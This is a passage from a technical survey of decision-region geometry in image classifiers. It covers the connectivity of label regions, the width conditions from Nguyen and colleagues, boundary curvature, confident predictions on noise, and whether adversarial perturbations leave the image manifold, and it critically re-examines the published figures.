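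Swaminathan and Akgün also compared trained and untrained versions of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100. The procedure filled all 2,000 loops for the trained networks. An untrained version gives the same label to all 10,000 test images, which leaves nothing to compare, so they subtracted from each class score its average over the test images to allow other labels to be assigned. On these adjusted untrained networks, the procedure filled 877 of 1,520 loops. It left the other 643 unresolved, but those loops don't necessarily surround holes. Only about 7% of the points in the initial patch had the right label, compared with 82% for trained networks, so the procedure had far more to repair. The adjustment also changes the classifier, so the difference isn't necessarily due to training alone.

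The main weakness is the sampling. One loop per class is a very small sample for a region in 150,528 dimensions, and Swaminathan and Akgün took the first four suitable images for each label instead of drawing them at random. Loops also cannot detect every kind of hole. Any loop in the wall of a hollow ball can slide around the cavity and shrink to a point. Similarly, a pocket of "dog" enclosed on all sides by "cat" would leave the cat region simply connected. One would have to start a path inside the pocket and fail to get out to discover it.

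### Network width

For some networks, connected regions are a mathematical necessity. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, prove this under three conditions:

- No hidden layer has more units than the layer before it, so none is wider than the input.
- The weight matrix of every hidden layer has full rank.
- The activation function, which the network applies to each unit's output, is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value.

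Leaky ReLU meets the third condition. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small positive factor.

The proof works backwards from the output. In the last hidden layer, the points where class i has the highest score satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so they form a convex set, which is connected. Undoing the activation function keeps the set connected because the function has a continuous inverse. Undoing the linear step also keeps it connected, because this at most adds the directions that the layer ignores. Repeating both steps for each layer gives a connected region in image space. The argument fails if a layer is wider than the one before it, because the layer's outputs then fill only a thin slice of the larger space. A slice can cut a connected set into pieces, just as a straight line can cross a horseshoe in two places.

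The guarantee no longer holds if the network has even one more hidden unit than inputs. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and three hidden units that had a disconnected region. Plain ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doesn't meet the third condition, and they constructed a narrow ReLU network with a disconnected region.

The theorem therefore does not explain the experiments. Swaminathan and Akgün's CIFAR-100 network uses ReLU, and its first layer applies 64 filters at each of 1,024 pixel positions, which gives 65,536 outputs from 3,072 inputs. The theorem does not rule out disconnected regions in such a network, yet every loop in the trained versions had a filling. Nguyen and colleagues recommend wide layers so that a classifier can learn disconnected regions when the data require them. The experiments suggest that networks wide enough to do so may still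 learn connected ones.

### Linear pieces and curvature

Label regions are easy to confuse with the linear pieces of a ReLU network. Each ReLU unit is either on, when it passes its input through, or off, when it returns zero. Wherever the on-off pattern of all the units stays the same, the scores are linear functions of the input (up to a constant), and these zones of constant pattern are the linear pieces. Take the function

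$$g(x)=|x_1|+|x_2|-1,$$

which a network can compute with four ReLU units, because |t| = max(t, 0) + max(−t, 0). The plane has four linear pieces, one for each quadrant. If the label depends on the sign of g, there are only two label regions, a diamond around the origin and everything outside it. Both extend across all four linear pieces.

Earlier theoretical work, cited by both Nguyen et al. and Fawzi et al., shows that the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. That number doesn't determine how many disconnected parts a label region has, because any number of linear pieces can fit together into one connected region.

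Inside a linear piece the boundary between two labels is flat, and it can bend only where it passes from one piece to the next, like the corners of the diamond. Over a larger neighbourhood many small bends can add up to a curve. Fawzi and colleagues measured this curvature near natural images. For an image with label i, they find the closest boundary point z, where another class j has the same score, and set F = fᵢ − fⱼ. A plane that contains the perpendicular to the boundary and a direction v along it cuts the boundary in a curve. At z, the curvature of this curve is

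$$\kappa(z,v)=\frac{v^{\top}H_F\,v}{\lVert v\rVert^{2}\,\lVert\nabla F(z)\rVert},$$

where ∇F is the gradient of F and H_F is its matrix of second derivatives.

Fawzi and colleagues computed the curvatures of the boundary for two small networks, LeNet and NiN, at points near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The boundary was almost flat in the large majority of the 3,071 perpendicular directions along it. It curved clearly in the few remaining directions, more often with negative sign than positive. The average sign is reversed when seen from an adversarial example just across the boundary, and they used this to detect small perturbations.

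The boundary curves in the same directions near many images. Fawzi and colleagues took the directions in which it curved most near 100 training images and combined them into a list of common directions. Near images not used to make the list, the boundary was also much more curved along the first directions in the list than along random ones. These first directions look like small striped patches at one place in the image.

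The model is also most sensitive along these shared directions. Noise confined to the first 200 changed the label far more often than equally strong noise perpendicular to them. For various changes, the table gives the length of the part within these 200 directions as a fraction of the length of the whole change.

| Change to the image | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
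| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient of the image | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The value for random noise is 0.25, because 200 of the 3,072 directions hold 6.5% of its squared length and the square root of 0.065 is 0.25. For LeNet, these directions hold about 41% of the squared length of adversarial perturbations, but only about 1% of the squared length of the difference between two images. This helps to explain the nearly straight paths, since moving from one photograph toward another changes the image very little along the directions to which the model is sensitive. The image gradient, which represents small shifts of the picture, has a value close to that for random noise. This shows only that such shifts aren't concentrated in the sensitive directions, though Fawzi and colleagues take it as a sign that the network tolerates them.

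In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) repeated the curvature measurements on larger CIFAR-10 networks, using a method that they argue corrects errors in earlier estimates. They also found mostly negative average curvature near test images, and much stronger curvature in the directions where the boundary is closest than in random ones. The boundary was flatter in networks trained on images that included adversarial examples (adversarial training). Changing the training method affected curvature more than changing the architecture did. They leave networks with plain ReLU units to future work. The second derivatives of those networks are zero inside each linear piece, so the formula can't detect a bend without some form of averaging.

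### Flat slices and separately trained models

A flat slice through a region in 3,072 dimensions shows part of its shape. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, take the plane through three CIFAR-10 images and colour each point by the label a classifier gives it. They repeat this for separately trained models. Convolutional networks produce similar maps across training runs and designs. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (a network without convolutions or attention) have noticeably different regions, and a plain fully connected network has more fragmented ones.

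The similarity of two models is the share of points to which they give the same label, measured on 2,500 points in each of 500 planes. With a standard optimiser, two runs of the same architecture agree on 83.7% of points for ResNet-18, 80.9% for the convolutional network VGG, 75.1% for the transformer and 66.5% for the MLP-Mixer. The ResNet-18 models have a test accuracy of 95.3%, so two typical runs can disagree on at most about 9.4% of test images, but they disagree on 16.3% of the points in the planes. This fits the idea that training determines labels more firmly on natural images than in the spaces between them.

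Fragmentation also depends on the network's width. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNets of many widths on data in which 20% of the labels were deliberately wrong. Narrow and wide networks had few regions per plane, but networks just wide enough to fit all their training data had many small regions, which differed from one training run to the next.

These maps are consistent with the paths of Fawzi and colleagues, because two patches of "frog" that look separate in a plane may join through any of the other 3,070 dimensions, as the two ends of the horseshoe join off the line. A slice can show that two patches are connected in image space, but not that they are separate.

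### Connected in image space, separate on the manifold

The image manifold is also a thin, curved slice of image space. A label region Rᵢ can therefore be connected even if Rᵢ ∩ M, the part on the manifold, consists of separate pieces. The connecting paths run through unnatural images. They are almost straight, so the halfway point between two photographs is nearly their average, which is a double exposure. Swaminathan and Akgün note that their filled surfaces may also stray from natural images, and even from the permitted range of pixel values.

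Nguyen and colleagues give an example where the manifold is known exactly. They rotated a single MNIST image of the digit 1 by various angles, so all the images lie on a curve with the angle as its only coordinate. One class contains tilts between −5° and 5°. The other contains tilts from −20° to −15° and from 15° to 20°, so it occupies two arcs on either side of the first. A network with one hidden layer of 784 leaky ReLU units classified every training image correctly, so the tilted class's region must be split along the curve from −20° to 20°. But the network meets the conditions of the theorem, so the region must be connected in image space.

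To find the connection, they slightly perturbed a nearly upright digit until the network classified it as tilted. They then checked 10,000 points on the straight line from a left-tilted digit to this image, and another 10,000 on the line from this image to a right-tilted digit. The network labelled all of them as tilted with high confidence. The images in the middle look upright, so they are adversarial examples, and the path connecting the two arcs passes close to the upright class.

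Connected label regions are therefore not evidence against the union version of the manifold hypothesis, in which a class may occupy several separate manifolds, because one region can extend across the gaps between them. Counting the pieces of Rᵢ ∩ M would require paths that stay on the manifold. This would be feasible for images with known parameters, such as rotated digits or the dSprites drawings, but for photographs it would require a reliable model of the manifold.

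## How much of image space does a classifier give to each label?

A connected region can still be large or small. On average, each of the ten label regions of a CIFAR-10 classifier takes up a tenth of image space, nearly all of which is noise. This would do little harm if the classifier labelled noise with low confidence. Most networks turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

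$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{L}e^{f_r(x)}},$$

and the largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence. With ten classes it can't fall below 0.1, and a sensible network would stay near that value on noise.

### Confident labels for meaningless images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network labels confidently, without starting from photographs. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps the one with the highest probability for each class. When the algorithm changed pixels independently, it took no more than 50 generations to find static-like images that an MNIST network labelled as each digit with 99.99% confidence. For an ImageNet network, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes had images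 above 99%. Evolving regular patterns instead raised the median to 88.11%. Gradient ascent, which changes all pixels at once in the direction that raises the probability fastest, also found mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence. The low median for static is therefore probably due in part to a weak search.

"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" suggests that a classifier may give a class a much larger area than its training examples occupy. The paper also describes retraining classifiers with the fooling images as a class of their own. On MNIST, the algorithm still found new fooling images after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, one round reduced the median confidence in new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%, perhaps because regular patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

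Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that high confidence is unavoidable for ReLU networks if inputs can be arbitrarily large. A ReLU network divides input space into finitely many convex pieces and is linear on each. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, it therefore stays in one piece beyond some α, where each score is a linear function of α. The difference between the fastest-growing score and each of the others then increases without limit, so its probability approaches 1. This holds for almost every x, provided that no two scores have identical linear coefficients in the same piece.

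Images have bounded pixel values, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. In practice, Hein and colleagues had to multiply uniform noise by a median factor of 8.1 before their CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence. After they moved the values back into the permitted range, the network's confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of the images. Even without scaling, its average confidence was 0.825 on smoothed noise, compared with 0.949 on test images. Their MNIST network's average confidence on smoothed noise was only 0.463, so the problem varies a good deal between networks.

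### Sampling a confident region

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli tried in March 2026 to measure how far such inputs extend. For each class, they consider all inputs to which the network gives that label with a probability above 0.9. They call this set a perceptual manifold, although it need not be a manifold. It is the confident part of a label region. They sample it as follows:

1. Draw every colour value at random, uniformly between 0 and 1.
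2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of the target class's probability, and move the image a small step along it.
3. Clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability reaches the threshold.

They then compute the covariance matrix of up to a million samples. Its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions, where D is the dimension of image space. The participation ratio combines them into an effective dimension:

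$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. A direction with little variance adds little to the ratio. For example, a variance of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in each of 3,071 others gives a ratio of 1.7.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. On ImageNet, with a threshold of 0.8, a standard ResNet-50 had ratios above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, and found about 135,000 dimensions. The samples for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise, as did those for a control prompt of random letters. CLIP can therefore confidently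 match noise to both meaningful and meaningless text.

### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues propose that this high dimension causes adversarial examples. If the confident region for "cat" extends in almost every direction, any dog photograph should be close to that region. They illustrate this with a simple model where the confident region is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions and semi-axes r₁ to r_d. The starting image and the ellipsoid's centre are independent random points of the cube. Each has a variance of 1/12 in every coordinate, so their difference has a variance of 1/6.

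In the D − d directions perpendicular to the ellipsoid, the starting image has to cover the whole difference, which adds (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance. In the d directions along the ellipsoid, the starting image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and it only has to cover the part that lies beyond the ellipsoid's surface. Treating the ellipsoid as a ball whose radius is the root mean square of the semi-axes gives

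$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{dist}^2]\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\left(\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac d6}-\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}r_i^2}\right\}\right)^{2}.$$

With D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 for d = 20 and 2 for d = 3,060. The second term can't exceed d/6, which is 3.3 in the first case and 510 in the second. A tiny ellipsoid would have an expected squared distance of 512 whatever its dimension, so a region has to be large as well as high-dimensional to be close to everything. For d = 3,060, the second term vanishes only at a radius of about 22.6, and a ball of that radius around the cube's centre would contain nearly the whole cube. No input can have two labels with a probability above 0.9, so ten classes can't each have such a region, and the model is only an illustration of the idea.

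### Eighteen networks

The hypothesis predicts that networks with higher robust accuracy have confident regions that are lower-dimensional and farther away. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. The participation ratio fell clearly as robust accuracy rose, and they found the same trend on ImageNet among networks with at least 70% accuracy on unaltered images. The squared distance from the starting noise to the point gradient ascent reached was close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. This distance can exceed the model's maximum of 512 because gradient ascent doesn't necessarily find the nearest point.

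Even for the most robust networks, the samples have far more dimensions than natural images. Their participation ratio is about 250, and TwoNN, the estimator based on the two nearest neighbours, puts their dimension at about 150, compared with 24 for natural images. The directions in which the samples vary most match those of natural images only slightly better than chance. A few classes come closer to natural images. One network with a robust accuracy of 71.07% has ratios of 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and its samples for these classes are recognisable. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy has ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and none of its samples are recognisable.

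### What the dimension figures measure

The probability is a continuous function of the input, so if it is above 0.9 at some point, it is also above 0.9 throughout a small ball around that point. Every non-empty confident region therefore has the full topological dimension of 3,072, for robust and fragile networks alike. A robust network's regions could not have a lower dimension, because the network must keep its label throughout a ball around each photograph. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread. Salvatore and colleagues found that TwoNN estimates keep rising with the number of samples, up to a million, and treat the estimates as lower bounds. The networks ranked in the same order at every sample size, so the comparison between them is more credible than the values themselves.

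The starting noise is a more serious problem. Uniform noise varies equally in all directions, so its participation ratio is D. The estimate from N samples is slightly lower, about D/(1 + D/N). For a million samples of pure CIFAR-sized noise, that is 3,063, almost the same as the standard network's 3,060. For ImageNet-sized noise it would be about 131,000. Gradient ascent hardly moves the starting images of a standard network, so the samples keep the spread of the noise. If the starting images were each a single random colour, with only three degrees of freedom, and the ascent moved them as little, the ratio would be about 3. The figure of 3,060 shows that a confident point for every class lies very near almost every noise image, but it doesn't independently show how the region is shaped. The link between dimension and distance is also partly built in, because short moves preserve the high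 ratio of the noise.

As a control, Salvatore and colleagues also started the ascent from natural images of other classes and measured the distance to the "truck" region. Across networks, these distances correlated strongly with the distances from noise and were slightly shorter. The region is therefore close to natural images as well as to noise, but this control doesn't measure the dimension of the samples that start from photographs.

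An older method provides better evidence on that point. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) start from a training image of another class and search only within a random flat slice of d dimensions through that image. They increase d until the search reliably finds a point where the target class has a probability of 50%. Two flat sets in general position meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension D of the space, as a line and a plane do in ordinary space. So if d* is the smallest slice dimension that suffices, the region behaves like a flat set of dimension D − d*. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet, D − d* was more than 3,000 for every class, and the choice of starting images had no effect. This measure also depends on the region's size and distance, since a slice is more likely to hit a large or nearby region.

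Comparing the network's region with natural photographs also exaggerates the difference between networks and people, because people recognise many images that no camera would take. Suppose cat photographs have a participation ratio of 20 and a standard deviation of 0.25 in each colour value. If they fill the middle quarter of a larger image and random static fills the rest, people can still see the cats, but the ratio rises to about 500. That is well short of the network's 130,000, so some difference probably remains. Nobody has measured the full set of images that people would call a cat.

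Dimension also doesn't determine volume, since very thin threads could pass close to every point of the cube while filling hardly any of it. Salvatore and colleagues argue that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, and they infer that networks confidently accept exponentially many images that people would reject, but they don't measure the volume directly. Hein and colleagues come closer by measuring networks' confidence on random noise, and their results suggest that the combined volume is large for some networks and small for others.

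### Does a smaller region make a network robust?

The evidence across the 18 networks is correlational, and adversarial training may change robustness and the spread of the samples separately. A fixed confidence threshold also selects different sets in different networks. On ImageNet, a threshold of 0.8 is above the 60–70% confidence that robust networks typically have on photographs they label correctly, but below the 85% or more that standard networks often reach.

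Fort and colleagues found the opposite correlation among ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Those with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and to 15 common kinds of image corruption. Larger training sets and wider layers increased both dimension and accuracy, while training on random labels reduced dimension. Averaging several networks, however, improved accuracy but reduced dimension. Robustness to random corruption is different from robustness to an attacker, and the two studies measure dimension differently, so both correlations may be real. But they rule out the claim that lower dimension always makes a network more robust.

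Changing the confident region directly would be a better test. Hein and colleagues came close to this by training networks to have low confidence on noise. A stronger version, called ACET, looks for the image with the highest confidence near each noise image (within 0.3 in L-infinity) and trains the network to be unsure there too. The table gives the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks:

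| Input | Ordinary training | Noise training | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Adversarially altered test images | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

ACET almost eliminated high-confidence predictions around noise without reducing accuracy. It also lowered confidence on adversarial examples, which it had never used in training, but confidence still separated those examples from ordinary test images barely better than chance. Removing confident labels from the noise therefore seems to help only partly near photographs, although Hein and colleagues did not measure robust accuracy.

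### Labels that stay the same when they should change

A label region can also wrongly include natural-looking images of other classes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed this with an invertible network, whose input can be recovered exactly from its output. A few of the output numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the class scores of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. This worked on MNIST and ImageNet, and a gradient-based version gave similar results on an ordinary ResNet-152.

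Some images will inevitably share the same scores. If an invertible network maps 150,528 coordinates to 1,000 scores and 149,528 ignored numbers, then images with identical scores form a set of 149,528 dimensions. A perfect classifier would also have sets of this dimension, but the problem here is that they contain images of different things. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the relevant evidence.

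Training against small perturbations can make this worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained this way are more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter an image's meaning. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns an image into a recognisable member of another class. A model that keeps its label for all changes up to a size larger than ε* must mislabel that new image.

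They tested this on an MNIST model proven to keep its correct label on 87% of test images under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. To try to change which digit an image showed within that limit, they slightly shifted or rotated digits of other classes and moved the image toward the closest one. People gave a new label to 37% of the resulting images, and to 88% of images altered by hand. The model agreed with the human labels on 60% of the automatically altered images and on 12% of those altered by hand, about chance for ten digits.

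A change of 0.4 is 102 grey levels, far more than the 8 levels usual for CIFAR-10, so the experiment doesn't show that current defences for photographs have this fault. Tramèr and colleagues expect the fault to appear in photograph classifiers once they resist larger changes. A measure of size would avoid the conflict if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, since one could then classify any image by the label of its nearest example.

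## Do adversarial examples lie off the manifold?

According to the manifold account, the small perturbation δ that moves a photograph into another label region takes it off the image manifold. A direct test would split δ into tangent and normal parts and check which one changes the label. This requires the manifold's tangent directions, which are unknown for photographs, so researchers use a substitute: synthetic images with a known formula, the flat set through an image's nearest neighbours, the output of a generative network, or the directions in which the training images vary most. Any error in the substitute carries over into the result. A substitute with too few dimensions makes some on-manifold changes look off-manifold, and one with too many does the opposite.

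### Letters with a known manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) avoided part of the problem by making their own dataset, FONTS. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, drawn at 28 × 28 pixels and then shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Six numbers describe these transformations, so the images of one letter in one font form a six-dimensional manifold with a known formula.

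They attacked convolutional networks with L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3, stopping as soon as the label changed. For each adversarial example, they then searched over the six numbers for the nearest image on the manifold. The search almost always returned the original image, so the distance to the manifold was about the length of the perturbation. The perturbation therefore left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

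EMNIST, a large collection of handwritten characters, has no such formula, so Stutz and colleagues took the 50 nearest neighbours of each adversarial example and projected the example onto the flat set through the original image in the directions of those neighbours. The distance between the example and its projection was again about the length of the perturbation. This calculation requires the original image, so a defender who sees only the altered one can't use it to detect attacks.

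They also give a theoretical reason to expect right angles. Suppose the loss is constant on the manifold near x. The gradient of a function that is constant along a surface is perpendicular to that surface, and most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. The assumption of a constant loss is the weak point. A well-trained network has a loss near zero on natural images, but the angle depends on how fast the loss changes along the manifold relative to how fast it changes away from it, and both rates can be small.

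### The random baseline

A right angle is less informative than it sounds, because random noise also leaves a low-dimensional manifold at nearly a right angle, as with the dSprites drawings. For the general baseline, take a vector r with n independent coordinates, each normally distributed with variance 1. Its distribution is the same in every direction, so one can rotate the axes until the first k of them span the tangent space. The tangent part then has an expected squared length of k, compared with n for the whole vector, which gives

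$$\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{on}}\rVert}\approx\sqrt{\frac{n}{k}}.$$

With the six tangent directions of FONTS, the normal part of random noise is 99.6% as long as the noise itself. With the 50 neighbours used on EMNIST, it is 97% as long. The near-right angles reported by Stutz and colleagues therefore can't show whether an attack is biased towards normal directions or unrelated to the manifold. A sharper test on FONTS would compare the tangent part's share of the perturbation's squared length with the 0.8% expected by chance.

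Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel made this kind of comparison in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, which also proposes a theory of how training shapes the boundary. Their substitute is an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image x into k numbers and expands them into an approximate copy x′. Slightly changing the k numbers one at a time gives k directions in image space, which serve as the tangent directions. They used k = 16 for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. They trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder only on planes and cars, and the ImageNet autoencoder only on goldfish and white sharks.

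They attacked the classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient of the loss, and measured size in L2. Then they computed the ratio R of the perturbation's length to the length of its tangent part. The average was 3.68 on MNIST, 5.59 on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on ImageNet. Random vectors would give about 7, 4.9 and 6.5. (The paper calls √(n/k) an upper bound on the average ratio for random vectors. It is really a lower bound, but the difference is only about 5% for k = 16 and below 1% for the other two.)

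Only the CIFAR-10 perturbations are more perpendicular to the manifold than random noise. On MNIST, the part of the perturbation tangent to the manifold accounts for 7% of its squared length, more than three times the 2% expected for random noise. In these networks the tangent part is not zero, as it would be if the loss were constant along the manifold.

### Effects and distances

Shamir and colleagues also measured how much each part of the perturbation contributes to changing the label. Adding only the tangent part to the image raised the target class's score, relative to the original class's score, by 8% as much as the full perturbation did on MNIST, 4% as much on CIFAR-10 and 2% as much on ImageNet. They also ran attacks restricted to tangent directions or to normal directions. The tangent attacks had to go about four to six times as far as an unrestricted attack, while the normal attacks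 had to go only 1–3% farther.

These results look like strong additional evidence, but nearly all of them follow from R. Shamir and colleagues themselves note that a classifier is almost linear very close to an image. In a linear classifier, the shortest perturbation points along the gradient g of the score difference, so g has the same ratio R between its length and the length of its tangent part. Three consequences follow:

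- The tangent part of the perturbation has 1/R of its length and meets 1/R of the gradient, so it produces 1/R² of the effect.
- An attacker who can use only tangent directions changes the score at 1/R of the full rate and must go R times as far.
- An attacker who can use only normal directions must go 1/√(1 − 1/R²) times as far.

The table compares the measurements with these predictions and with what k randomly chosen directions would give. Distances are percentages of the unrestricted attack's distance.

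| Quantity | Dataset | Measured | Predicted from R | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of tangent part | MNIST | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| | ImageNet | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Distance, tangent only | MNIST | 364% | 368% | 700% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 623% | 559% | 490% |
| | ImageNet | 570% | 550% | 648% |
| Distance, normal only | MNIST | 103% | 104% | 101% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 101% | 102% | 102% |
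| | ImageNet | 102% | 102% | 101% |

The predictions come within a few points of the measurements, except for the tangent distances on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the predictions are somewhat low. The random directions in the last column are unrelated to photographs, but they would also give tiny effects and long distances. Normal directions dominate mainly because there are so many of them, 2,944 against 128 tangent directions on CIFAR-10, so an attacker doesn't need the network to be especially weak off the manifold. On MNIST, and slightly on ImageNet, the network is more sensitive to an average tangent direction than to an average direction in image space.

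A purifier that removed the whole normal part of a perturbation, relative to these learned manifolds, would still leave the attacker with an invisible attack on ImageNet and a faint one on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the tangent attack moved the image by 0.849 on average, which is about half a grey level per value when spread over 150,528 colour values. On CIFAR-10, it moved the image by 1.87, or about nine grey levels per value.

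A lower-dimensional manifold would restrict the attacker more. Salvatore and colleagues used TwoNN to estimate a dimension k of only about 45 for natural images of the same size. With k = 45, the random baseline rises from 6.5 to 58. An attacker limited to 45 random directions would then have to move an ImageNet picture by about 8.6, or six grey levels per value, if the classifier stayed linear over that distance. Shamir and colleagues accept that their autoencoders may overestimate k.

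### How far the images lie from the learned manifold

The tangent directions come from the autoencoder's copy x′, but the attack starts from the real image x. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between x and x′ is 7.88, while the attack moves x by only about 0.30, a factor of about 26. On ImageNet, the distances are 38.76 and 0.15, a factor of about 260. On MNIST, they are 2.1 and 1.0.

An error of 7.88 is about 36 grey levels per colour value, which would be plainly visible. The same appendix gives a mean squared error of 0.0001 for CIFAR-10. If that is an average per colour value, the distance is only 0.55, which conflicts with the 7.88 figure. But even 0.55 is larger than the attack distance.

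Because of this gap, the experiment can't show that an attack moves a photograph off the manifold. The photograph was already well off the learned surface, and a perturbation of 0.30 at right angles to the original error would increase the distance only from 7.88 to 7.89. The experiment does show that few of the perturbations' components lie in the directions along which the autoencoder can vary its copy. Whether those are also the manifold's tangent directions at x depends on how much the manifold curves between x′ and x, which nobody has measured.

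The pictures are some evidence that the learned directions are meaningful. When an attack changed a handwritten 8 into a 2, the tangent part faintly darkened the strokes that close the two loops. When a plane became a ship, the tangent part coloured the grass blue. The normal part looked like noise in both cases. However, these are chosen examples, and the autoencoder can only produce picture-like patterns, so it would help to see what it produces from random noise too. On ImageNet the tangent changes were too small to have a recognisable meaning.

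### Adversarial examples on the manifold

An attacker can also search the manifold itself for mislabelled images. Stutz and colleagues trained a generative network for each class. They took a test image's latent code, the list of numbers from which the network produces that image, and changed each number by at most 0.3 to look for an image that the classifier mislabelled. On FONTS they could also use the true formula. The resulting changes were easy to recognise, such as rotating a letter or removing the tail from an 8 or the collar from a pullover. These mislabelled images were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually differed more from the original in their pixels.

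An on-manifold adversarial example must still belong to its original class. If a 5 is changed so much that it becomes a 6, a classifier that labels it 6 is correct. Stutz and colleagues therefore require the original label to remain the most probable one under the true distribution of images. They rely on the class-specific networks to ensure this, so the condition holds only as well as each network has learned its class. For celebrity faces, the networks were too poor to give realistic results.

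Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the ordinary mistakes a model makes on new images. Chen and Liu (2023) explain the logic in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Suppose that a model labels every natural image correctly and that natural images of different classes are at least 2λ apart. If an adversarial example closer than λ to its original were also a natural image, it would belong to the same class as the original. The model would then label it correctly, so it would not be adversarial. Therefore, if an on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could really occur, the model must make mistakes on natural images.

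Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, most clearly on FONTS and EMNIST, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. This suggests that the two kinds of attack exploit different weaknesses. Training with on-manifold adversarial examples also reduced the test error, especially when there were few training images. The benefit disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, where the generative networks were less accurate. It returned when Stutz and colleagues replaced these networks with adversarially chosen shifts, rotations and similar transformations.

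These examples can do harm even if they are generalisation errors. Test error measures how common mistakes are, but an attack looks for the nearest one, and even rare mistakes can lie close to almost every image. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) cut an MNIST network's accuracy on test images from 98.82% to 10.74% by changing the images' latent codes. This result should be treated with caution because the attack doesn't limit the change in pixels, and Xiao and colleagues concede that the altered images can be far from the originals.

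They also trained CIFAR-10 networks on one or both kinds of adversarial example. The table gives the resulting accuracies. The ordinary attack could change the image by at most 8/255 in L-infinity, and the other could change the latent code by at most 0.1.

| Training | Unaltered images | Ordinary attack | Latent-code attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| With ordinary attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
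| With latent-code attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| With both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

Protecting a network against one attack does little to protect it against the other, which fits Stutz and colleagues' view that there are two separate weaknesses. Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than ordinary ones, but the columns can't establish that because their limits differ so much. Against networks with ordinary training, the ordinary attack succeeded slightly more often than the on-manifold one on MNIST and ImageNet.

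### Equal numbers of directions

In another experiment, they computed the covariance matrix of the training images for each CIFAR-10 class and ranked its eigenvectors by how much the images vary along them. With the same L2 limit, one attack could use only the top 500 directions and another only the bottom 500. The network's accuracy fell from 92.14% to 12% under the first attack and to 22% under the second. When an attack could use all 3,072 directions, accuracy fell to 5.27%.

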